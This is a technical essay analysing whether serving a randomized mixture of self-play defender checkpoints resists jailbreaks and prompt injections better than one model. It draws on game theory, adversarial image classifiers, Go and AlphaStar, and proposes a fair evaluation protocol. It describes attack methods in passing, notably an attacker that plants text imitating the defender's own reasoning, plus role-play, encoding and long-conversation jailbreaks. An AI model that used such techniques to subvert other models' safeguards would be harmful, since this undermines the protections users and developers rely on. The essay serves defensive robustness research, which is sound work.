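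*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a related method for randomized classifiers, whatever the source of randomness. The developer draws several copies of the random choices, fixes them, and always takes a majority vote over them. The number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>500</sup> possibilities, whose natural logarithm is about 1,150, so this general bound is of little use for text. But a mixture of three defenders needs only three networks in the vote, because further copies would repeat them.

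The two-label result doesn't extend to every task. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed data with more than two labels on which a randomized classifier has a much lower risk than any deterministic one. They also found three conditions that the data's structure must meet for randomizing to help. Choosing whether to refuse is close to the two-label case. An agent that picks among many actions may be closer to the case with more labels, though nobody in this line of work tested agents.

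### The defender reads the prompt before answering

The main objection to mixing is that a chat defender sees the attacker's move before replying, unlike a player of matching pennies. It can give the best reply to each prompt, and randomizing can't improve on that.

*MAGIC* proves that a defender at equilibrium gives only the highest-scoring replies to a prompt. Call the highest available score *M*. If the defender sometimes gave a lower-scoring reply, its average would fall below *M*, and it could do better by always giving a best reply. The proof assumes that a best reply exists. If the defender also always has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores zero or more, then *M* is at least zero and every reply at equilibrium is safe.

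Liu and colleagues instead base their argument for Self-RedTeam on what the attacker could do. If any prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything.

MAGIC criticizes this result because, for a defender that varies its replies, it bounds only the average score on each prompt. A defender that gave a good answer worth 0.5 nine times out of ten and an unsafe one worth −1 otherwise would average 0.35 and still satisfy the bound. MAGIC's own theorem rules out every unsafe reply. A served mixture offers at most a guarantee on the average, because some of the checkpoints it draws can be unsafe on a prompt that others handle well.

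The objection applies to A and B as well. Whatever probabilities the developer chooses, the mixture's score on a prompt is a weighted average of the two defenders' scores, so it can't be better than the better defender's score on that prompt. A single model that resisted role-play as well as A and encoding as well as B would have a worst case of 10%, less than half the mixture's 22.5%.

Training may not produce that model, though. If no trained network combines A's strengths with B's, choosing between A and B is a game of matching pennies, even though each reads the prompt before responding. Mixing helps only because the trained models have these limits.

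Theory on classifiers leads to the same conclusion. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that mixing never helps with two labels if, for any two classifiers in the available family, the family also contains one that answers "yes" exactly when at least one of them does, and one that answers "yes" exactly when both do. The set of all conceivable classifiers has this property, which is why several theoretical papers find that a deterministic classifier is optimal. The set of networks that a developer can train with a given size and budget generally doesn't.

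Language models trained this way still fall short of the theoretical equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Their defender's win rate on harmlessness settled near 100% during training, yet the published Qwen version still complied with many disguised harmful requests in the later retests. A defender can defeat nearly every attack from its training partner and still have weaknesses that another defender might cover.

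### When over-refusal has a cost

The argument so far covers only successful attacks. A developer also loses something when a defender refuses a harmless request, and a mixture has no advantage over its best member in avoiding those refusals. Meunier and colleagues prove that without an attacker, randomizing never beats the best single classifier. Likewise, if ordinary users don't adapt their requests to the defender, a mixture's over-refusal rate is the weighted average of its members' rates.

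Suppose A refuses 2% of ordinary harmless requests, B refuses 3%, and C, which is safer partly because it is more cautious, refuses 9%. Suppose too that the developer minds one point of over-refusal as much as one point of attack success. Adding the two rates gives these totals:

| Defender served | Over-refusal | Total under role-play | Total under encoding | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2% | 7 | 42 | 42 |
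| B alone | 3% | 38 | 13 | 38 |
| C alone | 9% | 29 | 27 | 29 |
| 5/12 A and 7/12 B | 2.6% | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

The mixture of A and B now beats C, and adding C to it would make it worse. But the attacks succeed 22.5% of the time against that mixture and at most 20% against C alone, so the developer has given up some safety for fewer refusals.

This game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker gains nothing when an ordinary user gets a refusal. The guarantee still holds, because the over-refusal penalty depends only on which defender answers and so doesn't affect the attacker's choice between role-play and encoding. The developer can add the penalty to the payoffs and solve the table as if the game were zero-sum. The solution limits only the sum of attack success and the over-refusal penalty, so a developer who needs a firm limit on attack success has to impose it separately, for example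 by allowing only mixtures whose attack success stays below some rate.

The guarantee fails when the attacker's choices affect more than the developer's stated loss, or when the attacker's aims aren't the reverse of the developer's. The second condition holds by design in AdvGame, the system of Paulus and colleagues, because its attacker gains nothing by provoking gibberish. At an equilibrium of that game, the defender has little reason to prepare for prompts that produce gibberish, although a vandal who only wants to break the service would use them. A developer can still get a worst-case guarantee by computing the mixture as if the attacker wanted whatever hurts the defender most, but that mixture can differ from the equilibrium one and be too cautious for real attackers.

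Usefulness also affects the theorems about single defenders. In MAGIC's training, the defender scores 1 for a safe reply and −1 for an unsafe one, plus 0.5 for correctly refusing or answering and −0.5 for the opposite mistake. Refusing a harmless request therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a defender that refuses everything never scores below zero and counts as safe on every prompt. The safety guarantee alone therefore allows over-refusal, and only the requirement to give the *best* reply, worth 1.5 on a harmless request, rules it out.

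Liu and colleagues try to keep their game zero-sum by treating some requirements as limits on what each side may do, such as a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They write that the theorem then applies unchanged, but its proof depends on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything, which that rule forbids. The proof instead needs a defender that can switch to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This is possible only if the text of a prompt reveals which kind of request it is.

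A prompt often doesn't reveal whether its sender has harmful aims. A novelist and a poisoner could ask how a poison works in exactly the same words. The equilibrium that Paulus and colleagues describe avoids this problem by letting the defender's reply depend on the original seed prompt and its label, which a deployed defender never sees. With MAGIC's scores, if a share *h* of the people sending a given prompt have harmful aims, refusing earns 0.5 + *h* on average and answering earns 1.5 − 3*h*. Refusing is therefore better when *h* is above 25%, and answering is better below that, so a developer with a reasonable estimate of *h* still has one best reply.

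Randomness becomes useful again if an opponent can control *h*, for instance by copying innocent users' wording whenever the defender answers it. If the opponent could set *h* to any value, always refusing would guarantee a score of only 0.5, while refusing three times out of four would guarantee 0.75. But a single network can also randomize in this way by sampling its replies, so this is not a reason to keep several checkpoints.

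## Does the advantage survive an attacker trained against the mixture itself?

No one seems to have answered this directly for language models yet. Ma and colleagues' Gamified Red-teaming Solver produces a mixture of defenders, but they do not report training an attacker against the finished mixture. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers and Go programs, and most of it is discouraging. One well-known randomized classifier was less robust than a single network once researchers designed an attack for it. A Go program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence still lost most of its games to a new attacker.

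### What the equilibrium leaves out

The equilibrium of a restricted game covers only the models in the payoff table. Let *U*(*a*, *d*) be attacker *a*'s average score against defender *d*, and let σ be a mixture that draws defender *d* with probability σ(*d*). The attacker's score against the mixture is the weighted average

*U*(*a*, σ) = Σ σ(*d*) × *U*(*a*, *d*),

where the sum runs over the saved defenders. If σ is the equilibrium mixture, no saved attacker can score more than the equilibrium score, and neither can someone who picks among the saved attackers at random. For a new attacker, though, every *U*(*a*, *d*) in the sum is a number that the developer has never measured, so the equilibrium puts no limit on the total.

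Consider the hypothetical defenders A and B from the previous section. Serving A with probability 5/12 held both known attack styles to a 22.5% success rate, compared with 35% at worst for B alone. Suppose a new attacker trains against that mixture and finds that long conversations beat A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time. It then beats the mixture 5/12 × 60 + 7/12 × 30 = 42.5% of the time, so the mixture's worst case goes from 12.5 points better than B's to 7.5 points worse. If the developer adds long conversations to the table and solves it again, the best mixture draws A only 1/12 of the time and loses 32.5% of the time at worst, 2.5 points better than B.

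Exploitability puts a number on this gap. Ma and colleagues define it as the sum of what each side could gain by switching strategy while the other side stays put. Write α for the attackers' mixture. The attacker's possible gain is max *U*(*a*, σ) − *U*(α, σ), and the defender's is *U*(α, σ) − min *U*(α, *d*). The middle terms cancel when added, which leaves

exploitability = max *U*(*a*, σ) − min *U*(α, *d*).

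The figure depends on which opponents the maximum and minimum cover. If they cover only the saved models, the developer can compute both terms from the payoff table, and the figure is zero by definition at an exact equilibrium of that table. The figure is at least as large when they cover every possible attacker and defender, and nobody can compute it exactly.

A developer can estimate the part of exploitability that matters for deployment by training a new attacker *a*′ against the frozen mixture and measuring *U*(*a*′, σ) − *U*(α, σ). This difference is a lower bound, because a better attacker might gain more. In the example, it is 42.5 − 22.5 = 20 points, although exploitability within the population was zero.

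*U*(*a*′, σ) is more useful than the gain for deciding what to ship. A defender that loses 50% of the time to old attackers and 52% to a new one has a gain of only 2 points, but it is a worse choice than one that goes from 10% to 25%.

### What the solver's curve measures

Ma and colleagues published an exploitability curve that falls from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, but it almost certainly shows exploitability only within the population. In their appendix, they describe playing the saved attackers against the saved defenders and computing exploitability from the resulting payoff matrix. Elsewhere they define exploitability with a best-response oracle, which would also cover models outside the population, but they don't mention training any extra models to produce the curve.

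It is harder to tell which mixture the curve describes. An exactly solved equilibrium would give zero at every iteration, and so would a table with only one model on each side, so neither explains the starting value of 6.2. The pseudocode for the calculation takes a uniform mixture as input, with the same probability for every saved model. A uniform mixture is usually somewhat exploitable within the table. For A and B, its exploitability is 2.5 points, because encoding beats the mixture 25% of the time and the average over both attack styles is 22.5%. If the curve follows the pseudocode, it describes a uniform mixture of all the saved models rather than the equilibrium mixture that a developer would serve.

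Each point may instead score the previous mixture once the table includes the newest models. That would be closer to the outside measure, since those models trained against that mixture. Even then, the last point would leave out any attacker trained against the final mixture.

A low figure inside the table could also mean that the defenders have all come to behave alike, for instance by refusing in much the same way. Nobody can gain much by switching between near-identical models, even if a new attacker could beat all of them. Ma and colleagues report that the spread of the payoffs grew in the middle of training and then shrank, which they take as a sign of approaching equilibrium, but the spread would also shrink if the defenders had become alike. Their convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it describes the limit of many iterations, with the bonus for variety fading to zero, and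 the solver ran for only 15.

Every iteration already trains an attacker against a mixture of the latest defenders, so each new attacker tests the previous mixture. Only the final mixture, the one a developer would serve, is not tested this way. Testing it would mean training one more attacker, which would take only about 20,000 conversations.

### Do the defenders share their weaknesses?

A new attacker's gain depends largely on whether one prompt can beat several defenders at once. Wallace and colleagues report two relevant results in their work on GPT-Red, one on different models and one on snapshots from a single run.

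In the test with different models, an attacker was trained against nine frozen defenders. Attacks that succeeded against one defender did not always work on the other eight. This helps a mixture of different models, because an attacker who can't tell which defender will answer may submit an attack that doesn't work on that defender.

But the experiment doesn't rule out a weakness common to all nine. The attacker could query the defender it was facing and was rewarded for beating that one, so its training didn't favor prompts that work on every defender. Wallace and colleagues used many defenders to encourage attacks tailored to each model, because attackers trained against a single one tended to settle on a narrow set of strategies. Training against a served mixture would instead reward an attack that works on most members. GPT-Red found at least one attack of this kind. It learned to plant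 text that resembles the defender's own reasoning, which the defender follows as if it had written the text itself, and this reliably worked against a wide range of models.

The snapshot experiment used a task in which a low-priority message tries to make the defender break a higher-priority instruction. Attacker checkpoints from different stages of self-play faced earlier and later defender checkpoints. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every defender checkpoint, so the attackers ranked in nearly the same order whichever defender they faced. The later attackers did not necessarily win most of the time.

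A mixture cannot be safer than the best single snapshot if the same attacker, *a*\*, is the strongest against every snapshot. The mixture's worst case is then the weighted average of *U*(*a*\*, *d*) over its members. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, and that term is the worst case for one of the snapshots.

A mixture can do better than the best single defender only if the table has at least one crossing, where one attacker does better than another against one defender but worse against a second, as in matching pennies. A table with 15 attackers and 15 defenders has 105 pairs of each, so a program can check for crossings by looking at 11,025 two-by-two tables. A crossing doesn't guarantee that mixing helps, and the check covers only the attackers in the table.

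Ma and colleagues argue that their game has many such cycles, citing the wide spread of payoffs in the middle of training. But steady improvement on both sides would also widen the spread. They describe their attackers as getting stronger along one axis of the results and their defenders as getting safer along the other, which could happen without any crossings.

The GPT-Red attacker can query its target before submitting anything, so it may be sending a different prompt to each snapshot. If the snapshot were drawn secretly from the mixture, the attacker would have to settle on one prompt. The table could therefore show no crossings among attacker models even though individual prompts do cross. Training an attacker against the mixture is the only way to find out which matters more.

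### Nine rounds of Go

Go programs offer a longer record of attackers and defenders adapting to each other. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that trained attackers could beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, without playing Go well. The main method is the cyclic attack, in which KataGo's stones form a closed loop around some of the attacker's stones and the attacker captures the loop. Amateur players can easily learn to avoid this trap.

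Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to train the weakness away. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned the defender on games played 18% against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then fine-tuned the attacker against a frozen copy of the new defender. The defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95% of games. With a modest amount of search, it usually beat all earlier attackers too, and new attackers usually beat earlier defenders. As with GPT-Red, later models were generally better than earlier ones.

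The last defender was still vulnerable to a new attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained from an early checkpoint of the original attacker without access to the intermediate defenders. The new attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits (a measure of how much it searches before each move), and its training took less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender. It was less effective against a defender that searched more, but the final attacker of the nine rounds still won 42% of its games when the defender used 65,536 visits.

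That final attacker also beat every earlier defender, so a mixture of the saved defenders would probably not have stopped it. However, these attackers plan their moves by querying the defender's own network, and if the defender were drawn at random in secret, they would not know which network to query. Querying clearly helps, since the newly trained attacker won only 13% of its games when it played without search. Tseng and colleagues did not test a random draw.

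Three of the defenders looked safer than the last one because the attackers trained against them did rather badly. But the final attacker beat those defenders too, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. The same problem could easily make a mixture look more robust than it is, because an attacker gets a noisier signal when its opponent changes from one draw to the next, so its training is more likely to stall.

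The researchers also built a defender that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and cyclic attacks beat it too. They suspect, but haven't established, that the weakness comes from self-play, which both programs used in training. Two language models in a mixture could likewise share a weakness if their safety training was similar, even if their architectures differed. Members of a PSRO population usually have even more in common, including the base model.

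### A better attack on randomized classifiers

In its first tests, Pinot and colleagues' two-network mixture was clearly more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this gain disappeared under an attack designed for such mixtures. The usual attack can miss harmful changes to an image.

Projected gradient descent is a common attack on classifiers. It changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and keeps the total change below a limit. Against a randomized classifier, the attacker doesn't know which network will answer, so researchers adapted the attack to increase the expected error over the random choice of network. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers with two labels, each step of the adapted attack is the same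 as a step against one blended classifier, which may not be in the ensemble.

For example, two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, and an image lies 0.9 units from each boundary. The attacker can move the image by up to 1 unit. Moving it straight toward either boundary fools that classifier, so an ensemble that picks each classifier with equal probability is wrong half the time. The blended attack moves the image diagonally, which brings it only about 0.71 units closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier. The ensemble therefore appears completely robust on this image in the test, although its true accuracy under attack is 50%.

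Training the members to be different can make the test overstate the ensemble's robustness even more. If the members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, and an attack that follows the combined gradient stops making progress. The ensemble can therefore score better on the test simply because the attack stalled.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that goes through an ensemble's members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be sampled. For each member, it finds a change to the input that would fool it, combines that with the change so far, and keeps the result unless it raises the ensemble's average accuracy. They tested ARC on two-member ensembles built with the method of Pinot and colleagues, using five network designs on CIFAR-10. Under ARC, the ensembles were less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

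Reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients through the defenders, so a language-model attacker can avoid this flaw if its reward is whether the attack worked. With two equally likely defenders, a prompt that always beats one of them earns 0.5 on average, and a prompt that beats neither earns 0. But a graded reward can bring the problem back. Wallace and colleagues score jailbreaks by how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. With such a score, a prompt that draws mildly bad answers from both defenders could earn as much as one that draws a fully harmful answer from one of them. An attacker trained this way might produce only the first kind of prompt, which would make the mixture look safe even if the second kind existed.

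Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, using defences that differ greatly from one another. For CIFAR-10 they combined seven, including classifiers that randomly transform each image and adversarially trained networks of two designs. They ran 28 attacks, one for each defence and one for each pair, and solved the resulting payoff table for a mixture. Some options in the payoff table let several defences vote. The accompanying table compares each approach's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset.

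| | Best single defence | Mixture by Rathbun and colleagues | Mixture's accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 63.5% | 96.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10.6% | 44.5% | 72.6% |

The solved mixtures were also more robust than uniform ones. This fits the condition that members should fail on different inputs, since attacks designed for one defence fooled another only about 22% of the time on average.

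However, Rathbun and colleagues measured the 63.5% on 200 held-out images using the same attacks they had used to choose the mixture's probabilities. Each attack targets one or two defences, and none was designed against the finished mixture. Some of the attacks were also weaker than they could have been. A defence that applies five random transformations kept 47.7% accuracy under a standard attack, 15.5% under a new attack that averages over the randomness, and 8.2% under a version of the new attack that uses more compute. They used the weaker version of the new attack in the mixture experiments to save compute. The mixture's advantage may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

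### Adaptive attacks on language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, where stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, get past protections against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Results from fixed sets of attacks can therefore overstate robustness, for single models as much as for mixtures.

A single model can still do well against an attacker that adapts its prompts. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red query each of several OpenAI models and refine its injections, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. On attacks and scenarios kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attempts, depending on the test. But GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender adapted last. An attacker whose weights had also adapted to GPT-5.6 would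 be a harder test, and a mixture needs that kind of test too.

### What a fair comparison would involve

To find out whether the mixture is safer than a single model, a developer has to train a new attacker against each. The attackers that produced the mixture are unsuitable because the defenders were trained against them and the mixture's probabilities were computed from their results. An attacker trained against one option is also unsuitable for testing the other, since Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone against fixed defenders did well on those defenders and worse on others.

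1. Give every option the same attacker budget, meaning the same starting model, number of training conversations and number of queries before each final attack. Record success at several points along the way, so that it is clear whether the attacker was still improving when the budget ran out.
2. Train several attackers against each option, including some from different starting points. Choose the strongest on one set of prompts, and measure it on another.
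3. While an attacker trains against the mixture, sample each reply from the mixture with its real probabilities, and redraw as often as the live service would. Let the attacker know the weights and probabilities if a real one might, but not the outcome of the draw.
4. Train separate attackers against the individual members, using the same total budget, and try their attacks on the mixture as well. This protects the test from an attacker that fails only because it finds the mixture hard to learn from.
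5. Score all the options on the same held-out requests with a judge that played no part in training. Group the attacks into families, such as role-play, encoding and long conversations, and report the highest success rate for any family, with an interval.
6. Measure over-refusal on several sets of harmless requests, and report it next to attack success.

Step 4 gives a quick lower limit on the success rate an attacker can achieve. If an attacker beats one member 80% of the time and the mixture draws that member half the time, the same attacks beat the mixture at least 40% of the time, even if they never work on the other members.

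Reporting results by family requires more attempts. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from 25% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,100 attempts per family for each option. With that many, the usual 95% interval around 20% is about ±2.4 points. If there are ten families and the developer wants all ten intervals to hold at once, each has to widen to about ±3.4 points. These intervals only cover the sampling of attempts. Two training runs with the same settings can produce attackers of quite different strength, as the Go results suggest, so the results of each run should be reported too.

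Averages also don't show how reliable an attack is. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, argues that attack success rate alone is misleading, and that evaluators should also measure stability across repeated runs and transfer between models. Both are especially relevant for a mixture. If an attack always beats one member and never beats the others, and the mixture draws that member 30% of the time, the attack succeeds on 30% of tries. With a fresh draw for each try, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. A developer should report both the one-try and ten-try success rates, and use the same number of tries for the single models.

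If the mixture is safer but refuses more harmless requests, it might be fairer to compare it with a more cautious single model that refuses them equally often.

In the setting used by Ma and colleagues, comparing five options with three new attackers each would take about 300,000 training conversations, not counting the extra attackers in step 4. That is half of the roughly 600,000 they needed to train 15 attackers and 15 defenders. A smaller test could compare only the mixture with its best member. A developer should treat the mixture's advantage as real only if it comes out ahead by more than the uncertainty, at a similar rate of over-refusal.

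## Is the mixture better than the last checkpoint, or than the best one?

The equilibrium mixture's worst case, on the payoff table it was computed from, is at least as good as any single defender's, because a developer could put all the probability on one defender. If the attacker and defender cycled through the same strategies during training, the last checkpoint may be one of the worst, and the mixture could be much safer. If each defender improved on the one before, the last checkpoint does as well as the mixture. The evidence on language models points mostly to steady improvement, but none of the developers discussed so far has compared the mixture with both the last and the best checkpoint.

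### The last coin and the average coin

In matching pennies, if each player responds only to the other's latest choice, the defender keeps switching between heads and tails, and some attacker can always beat its latest choice. But a random draw from all the defender's past choices becomes harder to beat as play continues.

| Rounds so far | Defender's latest choice | Share of heads so far | Attacker's best score against the latest choice | Attacker's best score against a draw from the history |
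|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Tails | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Heads | 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 | Heads | 5/9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 99 | Heads | 50/99 | 1 | 0.01 |

The history ends up at the equilibrium here only because the equilibrium happens to be an even split. In the earlier example with defenders A and B, alternating best responses also switch back and forth, so the history is half A and half B, but the equilibrium uses A 5/12 of the time. A defender drawn from the history loses at most 25% of the time. The last defender loses up to 40% of the time if it is A and 35% if it is B, while the equilibrium mixture loses at most 22.5%.

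Fictitious play corrects this by having each side respond to the other's whole history. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues point out in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the history then converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Networks learn in small steps instead of jumping to a best response, but that doesn't stop the cycling. Let *d* be the defender's lean, from −1 for always tails to +1 for always heads, and *a* the attacker's. The attacker's expected score is *a* × *d*. If both sides follow their gradients with step size η, the updates are

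new *d* = *d* − η*a* and new *a* = *a* + η*d*.

The equilibrium is at *d* = *a* = 0, and each step multiplies the squared distance from it, *d*² + *a*², by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step until one of the players reaches the limit of always playing the same side.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, describe the same problem in a different kind of language-model self-play, where a model learns to write answers that people prefer to an opponent's. Many standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are forms of mirror descent, which limits how far each step moves the policy. In theory, the average of the policies it produces converges to the equilibrium, while the latest policy circles around it. The guarantee in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also applies to the average policy. Using that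 average directly means keeping the old models, which Wang, Ma and colleagues consider too expensive to store and serve.

### When the latest policy does converge

Magnetic mirror descent stops the circling by pulling each player towards a fixed reference policy, called the magnet. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, have each player choose its next policy π to maximize

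expected reward − α × KL(π, magnet) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy).

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The number α sets the strength of the pull, and η sets the step size.

They prove that the latest policies converge if α is above zero and η is at most α/*L*², where *L* measures how sharply the payoffs respond to a change of strategy. Each step multiplies the remaining distance, in the measure their proof uses, by at most 1/(1 + ηα). Their theorem also covers plain squared distance, and the coin game has *L* = 1 on the scale above, so with α and η both 0.1, the squared distance from the settling point shrinks by about 1% a step. Without the pull, the squared distance from the equilibrium grew by 1% a step.

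But the settling point is usually not the equilibrium of the original game. Suppose the magnet is "always heads" for both players, again with α = 0.1. The defender settles on playing heads 45.5% of the time, and an attacker who knows this can win 0.089 points a game. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes more generally that a fixed magnet leaves the final policy somewhat exploitable. Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore move the magnet to each new settling point and train again. In the coin example, one such move cuts the attacker's winnings to 0.012 points a game, and each further move brings the players about ten times closer to the equilibrium.

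It is less certain that moving the magnet works in general. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that it does, and they extend the proof to rounds of training that only approximately reach the settling point. *NashDreamer*, published two years later, reports no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet. The settings differ, since *NashDreamer* deals with games of many moves and hidden information, but the general question does not appear settled.

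Much language-model training already has a fixed magnet, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In attacker-defender training, a stronger penalty should make the last checkpoint steadier, but it also keeps that checkpoint closer to the starting model, whose known weaknesses the training is meant to fix.

These theorems also assume that players adjust their probabilities directly, whereas training adjusts a network's weights, which affect many prompts at once. Sokota and colleagues trained networks with their method on two small board games, and estimated exploitability fell. This is encouraging, but a chat defender has far more ways to fail. Sampling noise is a smaller obstacle, because *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) gives a variant whose latest policy converges even with noisy feedback.

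### AlphaStar: from a mixture to one network

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, played first as a mixture and later as a single network. In matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019, it beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each.

DeepMind trained a league of agents for 14 days, repeatedly freezing agents and branching new ones from them. It then computed the league's Nash distribution, the equilibrium mixture over the saved agents. According to its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, DeepMind drew agents from this distribution without replacement, so a player met a different agent in each game.

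Drawing without replacement is different from playing the equilibrium. If exactly five agents had a probability above zero, each would play one of the five games, whether its probability was 60% or 5%. A player who knew all five could identify the last one by elimination. Drawing without replacement is a sensible way to surprise a player over a short match, but a chat service that wanted the mixture's guarantee would have to draw with replacement, using the computed probabilities.

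MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that saw the game through a camera view, as people do. That agent had trained for only seven days, so its loss is weak evidence against using a single agent.

By October 2019, DeepMind had switched to one network for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings. Its October post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), identifies forgetting as the main weakness of self-play: an agent can keep improving while losing the ability to beat its older versions. Vinyals and colleagues trained three main agents, one per race, and mixed their opponents as follows:

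- **35% self-play** against the current main agents.
- **50% past players** from the whole league, with more games against those the agent tends to lose to.
- **15% repair work** against old main agents that it can no longer beat and past exploiters.

Exploiters are agents trained to find weaknesses. Three attacked only the main agents, and six looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. In smaller experiments, plain self-play produced agents that had high ratings but forgot more, as measured by their lowest win rate against past versions.

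AlphaStar's final networks ranked above 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft II players. So a single network trained against a varied population can be very strong without using its earlier versions, and it can also have some of the variety that a mixture provides. Vinyals and colleagues trained the networks to follow strategies sampled from human games, and DeepMind describes each network as representing many strategies.

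The switch doesn't establish that one network is harder to exploit than a mixture. Vinyals and colleagues do not report playing the final networks against a mixture of the league, and the length of training, the interface and the exploiters had also changed. They tested the networks through anonymous accounts on the game's public ladder, which they note did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. They stopped one round of tests early after players worked out what they were facing. People can attack a chat service as often as they like, and a fixed opponent is at the greatest disadvantage under repeated play.

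### Do language models cycle or forget?

A developer can look for forgetting by testing saved attackers against saved defenders. This table gives hypothetical attack success rates for three attackers and three defenders, numbered in order of training.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 55% | 10% | 50% |
| Attacker 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 65% | 40% | 20% |
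| Worst case | 65% | 40% | 50% |

Defender 3, the last checkpoint, resists the two newer attackers best but has lost much of its resistance to attacker 1, which succeeds 50% of the time against it and only 10% against defender 2. The worst-case attack success rate is 50% for the last checkpoint, 40% for the best checkpoint, and 30% for an even mixture of defenders 2 and 3. Serving the best checkpoint instead of the last would therefore achieve half of the mixture's 20-point improvement.

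The grid that Ma and colleagues made for the Gamified Red-teaming Solver looks more like steady progress. Its last defenders still stopped an untrained attacker almost completely, so they had not forgotten their earliest opponent. Forgetting could still show up in the middle of the grid, but the written results give no figures for that part. The grid is also weak evidence about plain self-play, because the solver's defenders train against a mixture that can include old attackers.

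Ma and colleagues link the cycles they claim for their game to the spinning top hypothesis from game theory. The top's height represents skill and its width the amount of cycling, so cycles are common among middling strategies and rare among the strongest. If language-model attack and defence fits this picture, a mixture helps most partway through training and least at the end, when the developer chooses what to ship. That would support using a population in training but weaken the case for serving one.

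In OpenAI's self-play experiments with a smaller GPT-5-series defender, Wallace and colleagues found that robustness to held-out direct prompt injections rose almost steadily. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved to new ones. Simple attempts to override earlier instructions appeared early, and attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning appeared later. If training were cycling, old attacks would become useful again.

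The robustness curve averages several tests, though, so a defender could get worse on one while the average kept rising. The small gain that Zhang and colleagues got from CoER's pools of past opponents also suggests that forgetting is mild. Severe cycling therefore looks unlikely in these systems, but developers would still need to check their own.

### Comparing with the best checkpoint

Even without cycling, the last checkpoint may not be the best. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting in image classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The classifiers kept getting better at resisting attacks on their training images, while their robustness on new images peaked and then declined. Stopping training at the peak avoided much of the decline. It isn't clear how strongly this carries over to language models, whose attackers keep producing new prompts,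 but a defender can still overfit to one attacker's style.

If a mixture beats the last checkpoint but not the best one, it may only offset the effects of training for too long. The fairer comparison is with the checkpoint that performs best on validation data, meaning attacks and harmless requests that the developer kept out of training.

The checkpoint with the lowest measured attack success rate tends to look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 20%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 500 attempts, the lowest measured rate will be about 16.7% on average, purely by luck. The developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts before comparing it with anything. The mixture also needs to be measured again on fresh prompts, because the solver picks its probabilities from equally noisy measurements.

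A checkpoint can look safe because the attacker that trained against it got stuck, as happened with three of the Go defenders described earlier. It is better to rank checkpoints by their worst result against all the saved attackers, then test the top few against newly trained attackers, as described in the previous section. The ranking should also include over-refusal.

### When the mixture collapses onto one member

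The solver gives one defender all the probability if that defender has the lowest loss rate against every attacker. Suppose defender 3 had not forgotten attacker 1 and lost to it only 5% of the time. It would then have the lowest loss rate in every row, so moving probability to it from any other defender would lower the loss rate against every attacker. The mixture would be defender 3 alone, with a worst-case loss rate of 20%.

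Vinyals and colleagues report that in AlphaStar's league, an agent called player 40 was part of the Nash distribution from its creation on day 20 until newer agents completely dominated it five days later. Throughout training, the distribution gave most of its weight to recent players. They take this as a sign that the league was neither cycling nor forgetting much.

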